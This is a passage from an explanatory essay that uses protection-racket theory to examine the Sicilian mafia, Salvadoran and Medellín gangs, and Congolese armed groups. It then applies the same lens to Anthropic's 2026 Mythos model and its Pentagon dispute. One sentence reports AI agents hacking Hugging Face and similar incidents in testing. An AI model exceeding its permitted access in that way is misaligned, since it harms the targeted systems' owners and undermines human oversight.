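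Gambetta admitted that it is often hard to tell protection against real threats from protection against threats that the mafioso has created. Some cases are in between. *Private States and the Enforcement of Property Rights* argues that a landowner who buys protection deflects thieves onto his neighbours. Suppose thieves take 100 a year in total, spread equally over ten farms. The first owner will pay up to 10 for protection. The other nine then lose about 11 each, so the next will pay up to 11, and the last owner will pay up to 100 because he would otherwise be the only target. A mafioso who sells to them one at a time at these prices collects

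100 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 293

This is almost three times what the thieves took. With five larger farms, the mafioso would collect only 228, which fits the paper's finding that mafia profits are higher where land is more fragmented. He did not send the thieves, but by selling protection to the neighbours he created most of the danger that the last owner pays to avoid.

In *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, Dimico, Isopi and Olsson used an official inquiry of 1881–86 that covered every town in Sicily, and found that the mafia's presence was strongly related to orange and lemon growing. They contrast this with explanations based on land reform. Land division may therefore not be the main reason the mafia appeared where it did.

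### Fifty thousand payments in El Salvador

In 2015 El Salvador had the highest murder rate in the world, at 103 per 100,000 people. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, were fighting over territory where they could extort businesses. They had an estimated 60,000 members and, unlike Gambetta's mafiosi, did little to settle disputes or keep order.

Brown and colleagues obtained the records of a large wholesale distributor that delivered food, household goods and medicines to more than 36,000 shops. Before delivering in gang territory, a driver stopped to meet a gang representative and phoned the company's security team. The team confirmed the price with the gang member and recorded the amount and place, which made it harder for drivers to invent payments and keep the money. Between March 2012 and March 2019, the team logged 51,576 payments, which ranged from 50 cents to $140 and averaged about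 $8.

The gangs charged more where they expected customers to have more money. They rarely looked inside a truck, but they could see what kind of shop it was supplying. The distributor could not choose a gang that charged less, because it had to pay whichever one controlled the street.

In March 2016 the two gangs agreed to respect each other's territory and set up a twelve-member committee to settle boundary disputes. Brown and colleagues compared towns where both gangs had been active with towns where one already had little or no competition, so the pact should have changed little. They scored each town by squaring each gang's share of the gang murders there and adding the results, as Cederman and colleagues did with states' shares of territory. An even split scores 0.5 and a 90–10 split scores 0.82. Brown and colleagues treated the quarter of towns with the highest scores as uncontested.

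| Outcome | Change after the pact |
|---|---|
| Murders, nationwide | down by nearly half |
| Size of extortion payments | up 20–25% |
| Extortion payments in more developed towns | up 35% |
| Distributor's mark-up on the deliveries nearest a payment | up about 12% |
| Retail price of medicines | up about 8% |
| Hospital visits for chronic illnesses affected by drug prices | up about 9% |

All the figures except the one for murders are for contested towns relative to uncontested ones. Contested towns already paid more before the pact, more likely because gangs fight hardest over the places most worth taxing than because competition raises extortion. To avoid confusing the two explanations, the study compares how payments changed.

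For each extra dollar the distributor paid a gang, it charged nearby shops nearly a dollar more. Its mark-up rose most on goods that people keep buying when prices rise, such as staple foods, so poor households probably bore a large share of the cost. Other distributors' medicines rose in price by about as much, which suggests that those companies were paying more too.

### Who kept the saving from peace

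El Salvador supports Lane's claim that a monopoly of force costs less to run, because the gangs needed to spend less on fighting each other after the pact. They seem to have put some of what they saved into collecting extortion payments, since arrests of gang members for making threats rose.

But the customers did not share the saving. The study has no accounts for the gangs, but suppose one collected 100 a week before the pact and spent 50 on fighting and collecting. If it collected 122 and spent 30 after the pact, it would keep 92 instead of 50. Of the extra 42, 22 would come from the people who paid and 20 from lower spending once the fighting ended. Lane's model predicts this when, unlike in Holland, the owners of a monopoly are not its customers. The pact was closer to a cartel than to a single monopoly, since each gang kept its own territory, like the rulers in Acharya and Lee's model.

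Other theorists expect competition to hurt the people who pay. *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (2023) summarizes a model by Konrad and Skaperdas in which peasants do worse under several violent protectors than under one, and worse than if they had bought no protection. In El Salvador, extortion payments rose after the pact reduced competition, but the model concerns people's overall welfare, and the pact also saved lives. Brown and colleagues roughly calculated that the cost of higher extortion cancelled much, and perhaps all, of the benefit of fewer murders.

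### What Medellín's gangs provide and charge

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has a professional administration, ample tax revenue and about as many police officers per head as Los Angeles. It also has about 350 small street gangs, called combos, in almost all of its low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. A typical combo has 15 to 40 salaried members and a territory of a few blocks, and makes most of its money selling drugs there. Blattman and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, about half of them in prison, and in 2019 surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

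The survey asked how often the state and the combo stepped in when there was trouble. On the scale below, 0 means never and 1 means always.

| Problem | State | Combo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone refuses to pay a large debt | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Someone is mugged in the street | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Two drunks fight in the street | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| There is domestic violence | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Someone is making noise | 0.43 | 0.19 |
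| Average of all 17 problems | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The combo was more responsive than the state in 31 percent of neighbourhoods. Combo members were usually nearby when city offices were closed, and they could use force that the police could not. Some combos openly sided with whoever had hired them.

Many combos collect a weekly fee, which residents call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. The median fee was about $1 for households that paid and $2 for businesses. The business fee was roughly 3 percent of profits, while city taxes took about 6 percent. Although 89 percent of businesses disapproved of the combo's fee, only 27 percent thought it was too high, compared with 54 percent who thought city taxes were too high. Even in neighbourhoods where residents said the combo charged fees, only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents said they paid.

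About half of the respondents expected threats or violence if they refused to pay, while the rest expected only to lose the combo's protection. The fee can therefore be extortion in some places and closer to a subscription in others. Combos charged outsiders such as bus lines and delivery drivers much more and seldom gave them anything in return. The Salvadoran records come from delivery trucks, so they may also show how gangs treated the people they had least reason to please.

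### Why gangs governed more near the police

Several combo leaders told Blattman and colleagues why gangs might do more to keep order, rather than withdraw, when the state provides more security and residents need them less. Keeping order gave the police fewer reasons to enter the neighbourhood, where they might seize drugs or scare off buyers. The leaders also believed that residents they had helped would not inform on them.

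Blattman and colleagues built a model in which a gang earns money from protection and from illegal businesses such as drug sales. Leaving out one term for diminishing returns, the gang's response to one more unit of state services is

change in gang services = (λπ − γ) ÷ 2β

where π is the possible profit from the illegal businesses, and λ is how much more governing helps the gang keep that profit as state services increase. The easier it is for residents to replace the gang's services with the state's, the higher γ is. The last term, β, is how quickly the gang's price falls as it supplies more protection.

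Let λ = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and β = 1. A gang with no drug profits responds by cutting its services by a quarter of a unit, since −0.5 ÷ 2 = −0.25. If it could make 10 from drugs, it adds a quarter of a unit, since (1 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = +0.25. In wealthy neighbourhoods, where the state is already dominant, λ can be negative, and a gang has little reason to compete.

A change to Medellín's internal borders made it possible to test the model. In 1987 the city replaced its 6 districts with 16, and the police and dispute-resolution offices began to serve only their own district. Neighbours on opposite sides of a new border could then be very different distances from the offices that served them. Over the next three decades, the city more than doubled its police per head and spent far more on civilian security, so blocks near their district's offices were more exposed to this expansion.

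The researchers paired nearby blocks across the new borders and compared them in 2019. The median difference in distance to their headquarters was 400 metres. At that difference, people in the closer block reported about 24 percent more governing by the combo and 11 percent more by the state, though the estimate for the state was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The increase in governing by the combo was roughly zero where the potential for drug sales was very low and about twice the average where it was very high.

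Combos hardly governed before the 2000s, when the local drug trade grew, so the results are about where gang rule developed. But the study has no block-level record of gangs from before 1987, so it has to assume that officials did not draw the borders around gang territories. The leaders also seem to have been wrong about loyalty, because near potential drug markets, residents trusted the combo less where the state was closer, even though the combo governed more. Keeping the police away is the more plausible motive, but there are no data on police movements in Medellín to test this directly.

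Blattman and colleagues think drug profits may also help explain why Salvadoran gangs behaved worse. El Salvador had almost no retail drug trade, so its gangs had less to lose from disorder. If this is right, a city that cuts its gangs' drug income could lead them to extort more and protect less. The researchers call these wider conclusions speculative.

### When the city sent civilians instead

Medellín also tried to win residents over with a programme to improve city services, which ran for 20 months from April 2018. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues helped to design and evaluate it (*State-Building in the City*, 2026). City officials chose 80 areas of up to ten blocks each, and the researchers randomly assigned 40 of them to receive extra attention. Each of the 40 got a full-time city liaison, two meetings a year with officials, a street festival where agencies explained their services,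 and help from a task force that handled complaints. This cost about $27,500 per area.

On average, residents barely noticed the programme, and their views of the state's security and legitimacy hardly changed. But where the state had already been relatively strong, its legitimacy (in the descriptive sense) rose by about 10 percent, and reported crimes and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 40 percent. Where combos had been stronger, residents saw no improvement, apparently because city officials kept fewer of their promises. That comparison splits 80 areas in half, so it is less certain than the overall result.

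The combos did not govern more in response. They saw the liaisons as harmless and worried mainly about the police. This fits the border study's explanation, since a social worker who arranges mediation is little threat to drug sales.

### Why these gangs did not build states

Unlike Tilly's great lord, who could destroy the armed rivals in his territory, a combo cannot destroy the Colombian police. It keeps order partly to keep officials away, whereas the lord built an administration to tax more. Blattman and colleagues suggest that gang rule may be most common in "semi-strong" states, which can ban drugs and threaten the sellers but cannot get rid of them. In such places the state helps create both the gang's main income and its reason to govern.

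El Salvador shows how vulnerable gangs are when the state uses its full strength against them. In March 2022 the government declared a state of emergency, and it has since jailed more than 80,000 people it accuses of gang ties. The gangs had extorted most businesses in their territories, but they could not defend those territories against the army and police.

Gangs also lack the backing that governments get from other power-holders, though many residents accept them. Medellín's combos scored 0.43 for legitimacy in the descriptive sense, against 0.58 for the state. But no court will enforce a combo's fees, and no bank will lend openly against them, so a combo cannot borrow as Holland did. Governments sometimes bargain with gangs. El Salvador's government negotiated a truce in 2012 but abandoned it the next year as opposition grew.

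These gangs also do not have to pay for expensive wars. A combo that provides protection assigns 10 to 20 percent of its staff to the work, or two to eight people. It can buy its fighters' guns and motorbikes with cash collected in the street, so it does not need to survey property or keep a treasury. The Salvadoran gangs killed thousands of people, but their war cost little compared with one that required fortresses or a fleet. This fits Tilly's rule that costly activities leave more organization behind.

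All three obstacles were present in Medellín and El Salvador, so we cannot tell from these cases which matters most. Sicily's mafia groups also operated under a stronger state. Gambetta noted that none of them ever defeated all the others, and that nobody properly understood why. Places where armed groups face almost no state, such as parts of eastern Congo, would provide a better test of how much the presence of a stronger state matters.

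## Eastern Congo: armed groups that settled and taxed

Since the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has lost control of much of the country's east. Armed groups there face a far weaker state than Medellín's gangs do. Some rob a village and leave, while others stay for years, collect taxes and judge disputes. Researchers have interviewed villagers who paid these groups and some of the men who robbed villages.

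### Why a bandit might settle down

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory continuously, yet most people there apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit whose army robbed people and moved on. The economist Olson (1993) tried to explain why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit like White Wolf loses nothing if his victims stop planting. Olson called Feng a stationary bandit. Such a ruler will also take a share of next year's harvest, so he has a reason to leave people enough to plant and to keep other thieves away. Olson called a ruler's stake in total output an encompassing interest.

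Suppose output is 100 times the share that people keep after tax. At a tax rate of 30 percent, they produce 70 and the ruler collects 21. At 50 percent, they produce 50 and he collects 25. At 70 percent, they produce 30 and he collects 21 again. A ruler whose only income is tax therefore does best at 50 percent.

Now suppose the ruler also earns a fifth of all after-tax income, perhaps from his own farms. If t is the tax rate, his total income is

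100 × (1 − t) × (t + 0.2 × (1 − t))

which is highest when t is 37.5 percent.

| Ruler | Tax rate | Output | Tax collected | Ruler's total income | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on taxes alone | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Also earns a fifth of after-tax income | 37.5% | 62.5 | 23.4 | 31.25 | 31.25 |

The second ruler would collect more tax at 50 percent, but his total income would fall to 30. Olson used this reasoning to explain why even a selfish majority in a democracy should tax less than an autocrat. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income, which is half in this example, would take nothing for itself. In Lane's account, owners who were also customers had the same reason to keep tribute low.

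All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay. Suppose people have produced 50, expecting him to take half. If he takes everything, he gets 50 once and nobody produces for him again. If he takes 25 a year and has a chance p of still being in control each following year, he can expect 25 ÷ (1 − p) in total. When p is 0.8, that is 125, so he gains more by taxing. When p is below 0.5, he gains more by looting. Olson thought this gave subjects a selfish reason to wish their king a long life.

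*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Olson treats rulers much like profit-maximizing firms, and gave Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson allowed for rulers who want armies and prestige, but those rulers still need revenue. His theory has more trouble explaining a ruler who will wreck the economy for an ideology.

### Coltan is heavy and gold is easy to hide

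In *On the Origins of the State* (2018; final version 2020), Sánchez de la Sierra asked what makes armed groups settle. Ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites in North and South Kivu, year by year from 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each village, trained local experts to compile its history, and checked the result against private interviews with six to eight households.

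Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is easier to tax than gold, the region's other main mineral. A miner produces about 20 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms. An armed man at a roadblock can easily see the bags and take a share. A miner's daily output of gold weighs between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, and miners sometimes swallow it to get it past the roadblock.

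In 2000 the price of coltan jumped from $90 to $590 a kilogram, as manufacturers rushed to buy it before the launch of Sony's PlayStation 2. The price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, when investors wanted a safe place for their money. Sánchez de la Sierra used American prices because fighting in Congo could affect local ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of each outcome when a price becomes 2.7 times as high (one unit on a natural log scale).

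| Outcome | Coltan price | Gold price |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the village or its mines | +20 | no clear change |
| Armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +6 | no clear change |
| Armed group charges a fee to work at the mine | no clear change | +4 (weak evidence) |
| Armed group controls the mine | +7 | no clear change |
| Armed group controls the village | no clear change | +12 |
| Armed group provides security in the village | no clear change | +15 |

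When coltan became valuable, armed groups fought over the mines, and some then stayed to tax and guard them. When gold became valuable, they settled in the villages where families spent the miners' earnings, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. The response to coltan appeared mainly near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out, which makes it more likely that the groups were responding to the ore's value.

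The same rise in the gold price also made it 7 percentage points more likely that an armed group ran a tax administration in the village, while the rise in the coltan price made this 5 points less likely. Groups that could tax sacks of coltan at a roadblock gave up some of their village tax offices and courts. This is better evidence than Tilly had for his rule that taxes which are hard to collect leave more organization behind, because he compared whole countries, whereas these villages were in the same region.

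However, different groups were active in the two booms. Rebels and militias held most of the territory in 2000, while much of the response to gold came from Congolese army units running illegal rackets for their own profit. The results on administration became stronger when Sánchez de la Sierra compared each organization only with itself, but the results on where groups settled depend more on which groups were present.

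### Were villagers better off?

The survey recorded 615 episodes in which an armed group controlled a village.

| Who controlled the village | Episodes | Households that considered them legitimate | Years with a tax administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside groups, often foreign | 229 | 17% | 68% |
| Congolese army units | 159 | 69% | 16% |
| Regional militias | 115 | 20% | 68% |
| Village militias | 112 | 75% | 47% |

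Legitimacy here means whether people accepted a group, and the researchers asked about it only in North Kivu. Groups with more administration were not more widely accepted. Army units seldom ran a tax office, yet most households accepted them, perhaps because they belonged to the national army.

To measure welfare, Sánchez de la Sierra combined purchases of livestock, the number of weddings (which are expensive) and the number of people who moved into the village. Villages under a militia scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than they otherwise would have, and villages under army units 0.32 higher. Outside groups made no clear difference.

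Armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper. So Sánchez de la Sierra also used a 2003 peace agreement, under which several groups left their villages for reasons largely unrelated to local conditions. The estimated benefit of a militia rose to 0.71 standard deviations, and the effect of outside groups was still unclear. But the gain came almost entirely from people moving in, and livestock purchases and weddings did not clearly increase. Newcomers may have valued the safety, but the estimate does not show that residents became richer.

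Olson's theory explains why outside groups taxed regularly and ran courts, but not why villagers gained more from militias, since any settled ruler should have an encompassing interest. Sánchez de la Sierra argues that militias and the army cared somewhat about the population. On average, 93 percent of a village militia's leading members belonged to the village chief's ethnic group, compared with 19 percent for outside groups. Militia members may also have had relatives, fields or livestock in the village, like the second ruler in the example.

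### What happened when the army drove a group out

The Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR) includes remnants of the forces that carried out the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. From 2005, some of its units settled in Basile, a remote chiefdom in South Kivu, where they ran courts and collected about $65 a year from each household. Armed groups attacked these villages half as often as villages elsewhere. In one area, chiefs had asked the FDLR for protection, and it sent five or six fighters to each village in weekly shifts.

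In March 2009 about 22,000 Congolese and 8,000 United Nations soldiers began Operation Kimia II against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The fighters left Basile without a battle and set up camps in the nearby Itombwe forest. The army took over most of the villages but often kept its soldiers in distant barracks.

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) compares these villages with others before and after the operation. It estimates that the share of villages the FDLR attacked in a year rose by 24 percentage points, which implies a rise from 7 to about 31 percent, although the paper's text describes it as a rise from 7 to 24 percent. Kidnapping rose by 23 points, plunder by 20 and rape by 12. The attacks continued for four to five years, until the army established firmer control and the fighters moved away.

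The attackers were often the same men who had collected the taxes, and some victims knew them by name. One armed man interviewed for *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) said that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it."

Taxing a village brought in about $17,900 a year, or $1,490 a month, while a single raid brought in about $5,465. A group that expected to hold a village for more than 3.7 months (5,465 ÷ 1,490) therefore made more by taxing it. After Kimia II, the FDLR could not expect to tax these villages again, so it stood to make more by looting them.

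The evidence counts against two other explanations, that the fighters wanted revenge or that they robbed people because they had become poor. Henn and colleagues found that richer households were at greater risk, but that officials, militia members and the chief's relatives were not. Attacks meant to steal accounted for about 90 percent of the increase. The FDLR also did not step up its attacks on villages it could still tax regularly, as it might have done if it had simply needed money. The evidence for looting is strong, though it comes from only 18 sampled villages in Basile and depends partly on people's memories.

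In purely financial terms, the Kimia II operation helped villagers. Taxes fell from about $67 to $40 a household, and most of what remained went informally to soldiers and officials. Even counting the value of stolen goods, households lost about $24 a year less than before.

By Tilly's test, the FDLR had been running a protection racket, at least in part. When it stopped collecting taxes, the main new danger came from its own fighters, so villagers had been paying partly to keep those fighters from attacking them. Attacks by other groups did not rise after the FDLR left, which suggests that its defence against outsiders had been worth less than it seemed, but the army's arrival may also have kept those groups away.

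### Buying armed groups off

The government had earlier tried negotiation. The 2003 agreement, made at Sun City, South Africa, gave rebels and militias places in the national army. In the villages these groups had controlled, the state's share of control rose from under 10 percent to 40 percent within three years, while the share of villages suffering violence fell from 30 percent to under 10. Part of the fall in violence may reflect the end of a major war, but Henn and colleagues found no rise in plunder like the one after Kimia II.

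New armed groups multiplied after the agreement, and some openly demanded government posts or senior army ranks. Former rebels kept their own chains of command inside the army, and several led mutinies. European kings also placated rivals with offices, but in eastern Congo the offer seems to have encouraged new rivals. Henn and colleagues infer this only from the timing and the groups' demands, so other causes may have contributed.

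### Groups that taxed without becoming states

The NDC-R, a militia formed in 2008, came close to Tilly's picture of a state in the making. By 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It held censuses, audited taxpayers, punished theft and had an anthem. It also collected a 10 percent tax on business turnover, a rate it set to compete with the government's.

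Armed groups in the region also treated customary chiefs much as European kings had treated local notables. In *Indirect Rule*, Henn, Marchais and colleagues (2024) studied 256 episodes of armed rule in 106 villages and found that groups were more likely to govern through chiefs where the chiefs were powerful. In *On the Origins of Direct Rule* (2024), the same team found that groups later tended to take over more of the governing and taxing themselves.

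Such groups do not become states partly because officials, registers and courts take time to pay for themselves, and a stronger army can drive a group out at any moment, as happened in Basile. No group has defeated all the others either. In 2017, 132 were active, and people also form new ones for their own defence. *Social Origins of Militias*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Marchais and colleagues, describes how communities supported militias called "Outraged Citizens" after the state withdrew and insecurity rose. These militias fit Tilly's account poorly, because villagers wanted the protection and helped to organize it.

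Outside sponsors can keep a group going whether or not it governs well. The M23 rebels, whom the United States says Rwanda's army supports, captured the city of Uvira in South Kivu on 10 December 2025, six months after Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement. The conflict-monitoring organization ACLED argues in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend* (2026) that such agreements consistently neglect the local groups allied with each side. Some of M23's allies in the highlands of South Kivu kept fighting even after its support declined, ACLED reports. A sponsor's money can replace village taxes and so give a group less reason to protect villagers, but none of these sources measures what M23 or its allies now collect.

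Under the 2025 agreement, Congo promised to dismantle the FDLR and Rwanda promised to disengage from eastern Congo. In March 2026 the Congolese army began a new campaign to disarm the group. According to RANE's *Congo Army Launches Push to Disarm Rwanda-Linked FDLR Rebels* (2026), the army planned to encourage fighters to surrender first, receive them in the city of Kisangani and send them back to Rwanda. It would use force if necessary. Fighters who return to Rwanda cannot rob the villages they used to tax, but if the army only pushes them back into the forest, the evidence from Basile suggests that those villages will need soldiers nearby for several years.

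## Anthropic and the US government in 2026: who protects whom from AI

Villagers in Basile had paid the FDLR partly for protection from its own fighters. In 2026 critics accused Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, of something similar. Anthropic had built a model that could break into much of the world's software, and it offered the model to selected organizations so they could repair their own software. The US government had declared Anthropic a security risk a month earlier, but some government agencies wanted the model too.

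### A model for defenders only

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

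Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own programs and in open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

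By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House had earlier opposed a smaller expansion, to 120 companies. The White House cited security and also worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left for government customers, which Anthropic denied. On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access.

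### What the critics said

Madhavi Singh, writing about antitrust law on the website ProMarket, described the project as a private league guarding civilization against a risk "quite literally, of their own making." Singh worried most about companies outside the league. Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals could secure theirs, and the security firm CrowdStrike got a tool that its smaller competitors lacked. In Lane's terms, this advantage was a protection rent. Singh wanted the Justice Department to review the arrangement. Singh also pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, and that the predicted harm never occurred.

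Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026) that AI companies rush ahead, cause serious problems, and then stop to write letters asking governments and the security industry to sort out the consequences.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). On this view, the company frightens people so that the government will write rules that suit it. In August another investor, Gavin Baker, repeated a claim he had heard from others that Anthropic wanted a future in which only it and the US government decided who could use the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a long public defence,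 according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) thought Anthropic was right to warn others but objected that it had brought in no labour union, civil society group or AI accountability organization.

Sacks thinks the companies exaggerate the danger, while Singh and Martin mainly blame them for creating it. Either could make protection a racket under Tilly's test, but proving each requires different evidence.

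### Was the danger real?

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one score for each model. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months.

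It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Among 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits had also paid for much more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

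So Anthropic had not invented the danger, at least for exploits, but it is harder to say how much harm the danger would have caused. By September Martin saw very little evidence that criminals had used AI to damaging effect, and credited the companies with releasing their models carefully. The summer could have been quiet because the protection worked or because there was little to protect against.

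Martin noted growing worry about AI companies losing control of their own software. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported similar accidents during testing. In these cases the danger did come from the protectors, but unintentionally. It was more like an early modern king's unpaid soldiers robbing his subjects than a racketeer sending his men to do it.

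### Would it have come without Anthropic?

Anthropic answers the charge that it created the danger by saying that others would soon have created it anyway, so defenders needed a head start. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer cannot cut off a criminal who uses it.

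These forecasts have held up fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organizations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious actors.

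On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the leading open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. That was between mid-March and mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The estimate is too rough to show that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, but it was dangerous. Later that month, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

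Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, so without it, a similarly capable model would have been due around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 given the uncertainty. Anthropic therefore probably brought the danger forward by some months, and used part of that time to help defenders prepare.

But the trend consists of models built by Anthropic and the companies it is racing. Each company can truthfully say that its rivals would go ahead if it held back, just as two neighbouring princes can each point to the other's army. The reply defends one company's decision well but is much weaker as a defence of the industry.

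Anthropic also differed from a racketeer because it kept the model from attackers whether or not anyone joined the project, so organizations that stayed out faced no threat of punishment. Its later conduct complicates this contrast. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Within ten days it publicly released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Testers had found no method that broke through those safeguards in all cases, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. After the release, other organizations also had to guard against misuse of Anthropic's own product.

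### What protection cost

The $100 million in credits averaged about $2 million for each of the about 50 initial partners. After using their credits, partners were to pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text or code) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. At those prices, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750 (100 × 25 + 10 × 125), so the average partner's credits would cover about 530 such scans.

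Members thus got their first months of protection free, which is hard to reconcile with tribute. Whether the later price included tribute depends on what the model costs to run. Anthropic could also earn its return from other products, such as Claude Security, which scans customers' code with Anthropic's publicly available models.

Labour may have been the larger burden. Someone has to check each reported flaw, write a repair and get users to install it, and Anthropic described this work as the new bottleneck. If each of the 10,000 flaws took ten hours, the total would be 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person. Some security teams complained that AI was overwhelming them with bugs that hardly mattered. This supports Martin's complaint better than the charge of racketeering, since Anthropic did not collect what the others spent.

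Organizations outside the project could buy weaker protection elsewhere, often cheaply. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. Singh's concern about unequal protection still applies to exploits that only the strongest models could find, and was most serious in the first months.

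### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The government's quarrel with Anthropic began before Mythos, over the terms of a sale. The fullest account is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

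On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the changeover. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

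Part of this was an ordinary contract dispute. A buyer that cannot get the terms it wants can go elsewhere, and an army has good reason to want a tool that will work in any lawful operation. Thayer (2026) sided with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical technology cannot reserve control over its lawful military use. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could simply have declined to buy.

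Hegseth threatened to do more than stop buying from Anthropic. Using the Defense Production Act would have been extraction in Tilly's sense, because the state would have forced a domestic producer to supply the means of war. The wider boycott threatened Anthropic's other business unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms, which is closer to a racketeer's offer than anything in Project Glasswing.

The concept of state making fits Hegseth's language better than it fits the facts. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, much as a king might have spoken of a lord who had grown too powerful. But Anthropic commanded no forces, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

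### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic could sue, unlike the lords the Tudors disarmed. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so the cases went to two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every point on 27 August. The law at issue there concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found no good reason to think Anthropic would. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his senior officials had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Government agencies had since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin thought both facts were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

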